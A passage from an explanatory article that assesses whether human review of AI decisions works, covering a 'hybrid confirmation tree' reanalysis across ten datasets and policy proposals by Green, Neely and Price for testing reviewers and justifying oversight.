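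For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI. If each person is right with probability p, the AI with probability a, and all their errors are independent, then

accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

In this procedure, a second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree. The final decision is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person backs that one. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the procedure is right in 92.8% of cases and needs a second person in 26%.

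Berger and colleagues tested this on ten existing datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. The data contained over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The researchers used answers that people had given without AI to calculate what every possible pair of people would have decided under the procedure. They compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

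The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and was about equal in two. The three in which it did worse all involved spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right about those only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgment was barely better than chance.

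Most of the gain came from disagreements in which the AI was right.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Advised person ended up right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

In 100 average cases, advised people would get about 17 or 18 of the disputed ones right, and the second person would get about 21. Accepting the AI's answer in every dispute would also give 21. These averages suggest that the tree does better than advice because it avoids the first person's resistance to the AI, and that the second person adds little skill in recognising when the AI is wrong.

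The tree was right about 10 percentage points more often than advised people when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong. If these differences held, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. It would do harm with an AI that failed as badly as the one in the heart-sound trial, but the first person and the AI would suddenly disagree much more often, which would be a visible warning.

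The procedure also needs more staff. A second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the people who received advice worked alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra labour, and a fairer comparison would also give advised reviewers a second opinion on disputed cases. The gain also depended on the second person's skill. The weakest third of reviewers gained 17 points over AI advice when paired with someone from the strongest third, but lost about one point when paired with another weak reviewer.

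Nobody has shown that the gains would hold in a workplace. In the reanalysis, the second person did not know that anyone disagreed. A senior doctor who sees only disputed cases would know that each one is disputed, and might ask what the AI said. An employer could prevent this by mixing in some cases on which the first doctor and the AI agreed.

The hybrid confirmation tree can't catch false confirmations, because the process ends as soon as the person and the AI agree. In the melanoma study, one of the ten datasets, the tree would have made final every answer on which the clinicians and the AI initially agreed, including 150 wrong ones. The clinicians in the study were free to reconsider, and they corrected 19 of those wrong answers but also abandoned 58 right ones.

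Making those answers final would therefore have saved 39 correct diagnoses, or 2.6% of the total. Berger and colleagues estimate the tree's total gain for these dermatologists at about 3 points, so most of it may come from not letting them change an answer the AI agreed with. The long gap between readings probably made the clinicians less consistent than they would be if they saw the AI's advice right after giving their first answer.

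The tree would miss shared prejudices in the same way. If the first person and the AI both reject a job applicant because of a stereotype, the second person never sees the application. Checking a random sample of cases where the first person and the AI agree could show how common this is, if the checkers had better evidence than the first reviewer, such as a biopsy result or a trial period at work.

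### Who has to show that review works

Many organisations rely on human review without evidence of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs (BMJ Future Health, 2026). The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns in a brief on diagnostic safety that this depends on people being effective and consistent reviewers, an assumption that "does not always hold true".

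Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Chen, makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require, and that requiring it anyway legitimises flawed algorithms. If critics object that a risk score is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that a person makes the final decision. If that decision turns out badly, the agency and the software vendor can blame the person.

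In the European hiring experiment, the professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, yet an employer using either could truthfully tell applicants that a person had made every decision.

There is still a good case for keeping human reviewers, who can consider facts that no database contains, make an exception when a rule would be cruel, and answer for the result. The Allegheny County call screeners were less likely to follow scores that were wrong, and a minority of the bail judges improved on the algorithm. If officials in the Dutch benefits scandal had been able to forgive a missing signature, they would have spared families enormous debts.

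But the value of discretion depends on the conditions in which people exercise it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* presents a commentary that lists four requirements: reviewers need to know how the system works, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. A hospital can confirm that it meets all four without learning whether its clinicians catch errors. The physicians in the heart-sound trial were free to reject the AI's answers, but few of them noticed that it was failing.

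Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Neely suggests testing reviewers by inserting known errors into their work and measuring how many they catch. The sample would have to be fairly large. If reviewers caught 10 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be from 27% to 73%, whereas catching 100 of 200 would narrow the range to between 43% and 57%. The test should also include correct outputs that reviewers are likely to find surprising, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Some of the planted errors should fit what reviewers already believe, since confirmation bias makes these the hardest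 to catch.

Because human review has limits, the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to check random samples of its work once it is in use, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Systems that passed could serve patients in places with too few doctors to review every output. If reviewers failed a test like Neely's, Price would ask whether the AI was safe enough to work without them, while Green would not let an agency use their review to justify adopting the algorithm.
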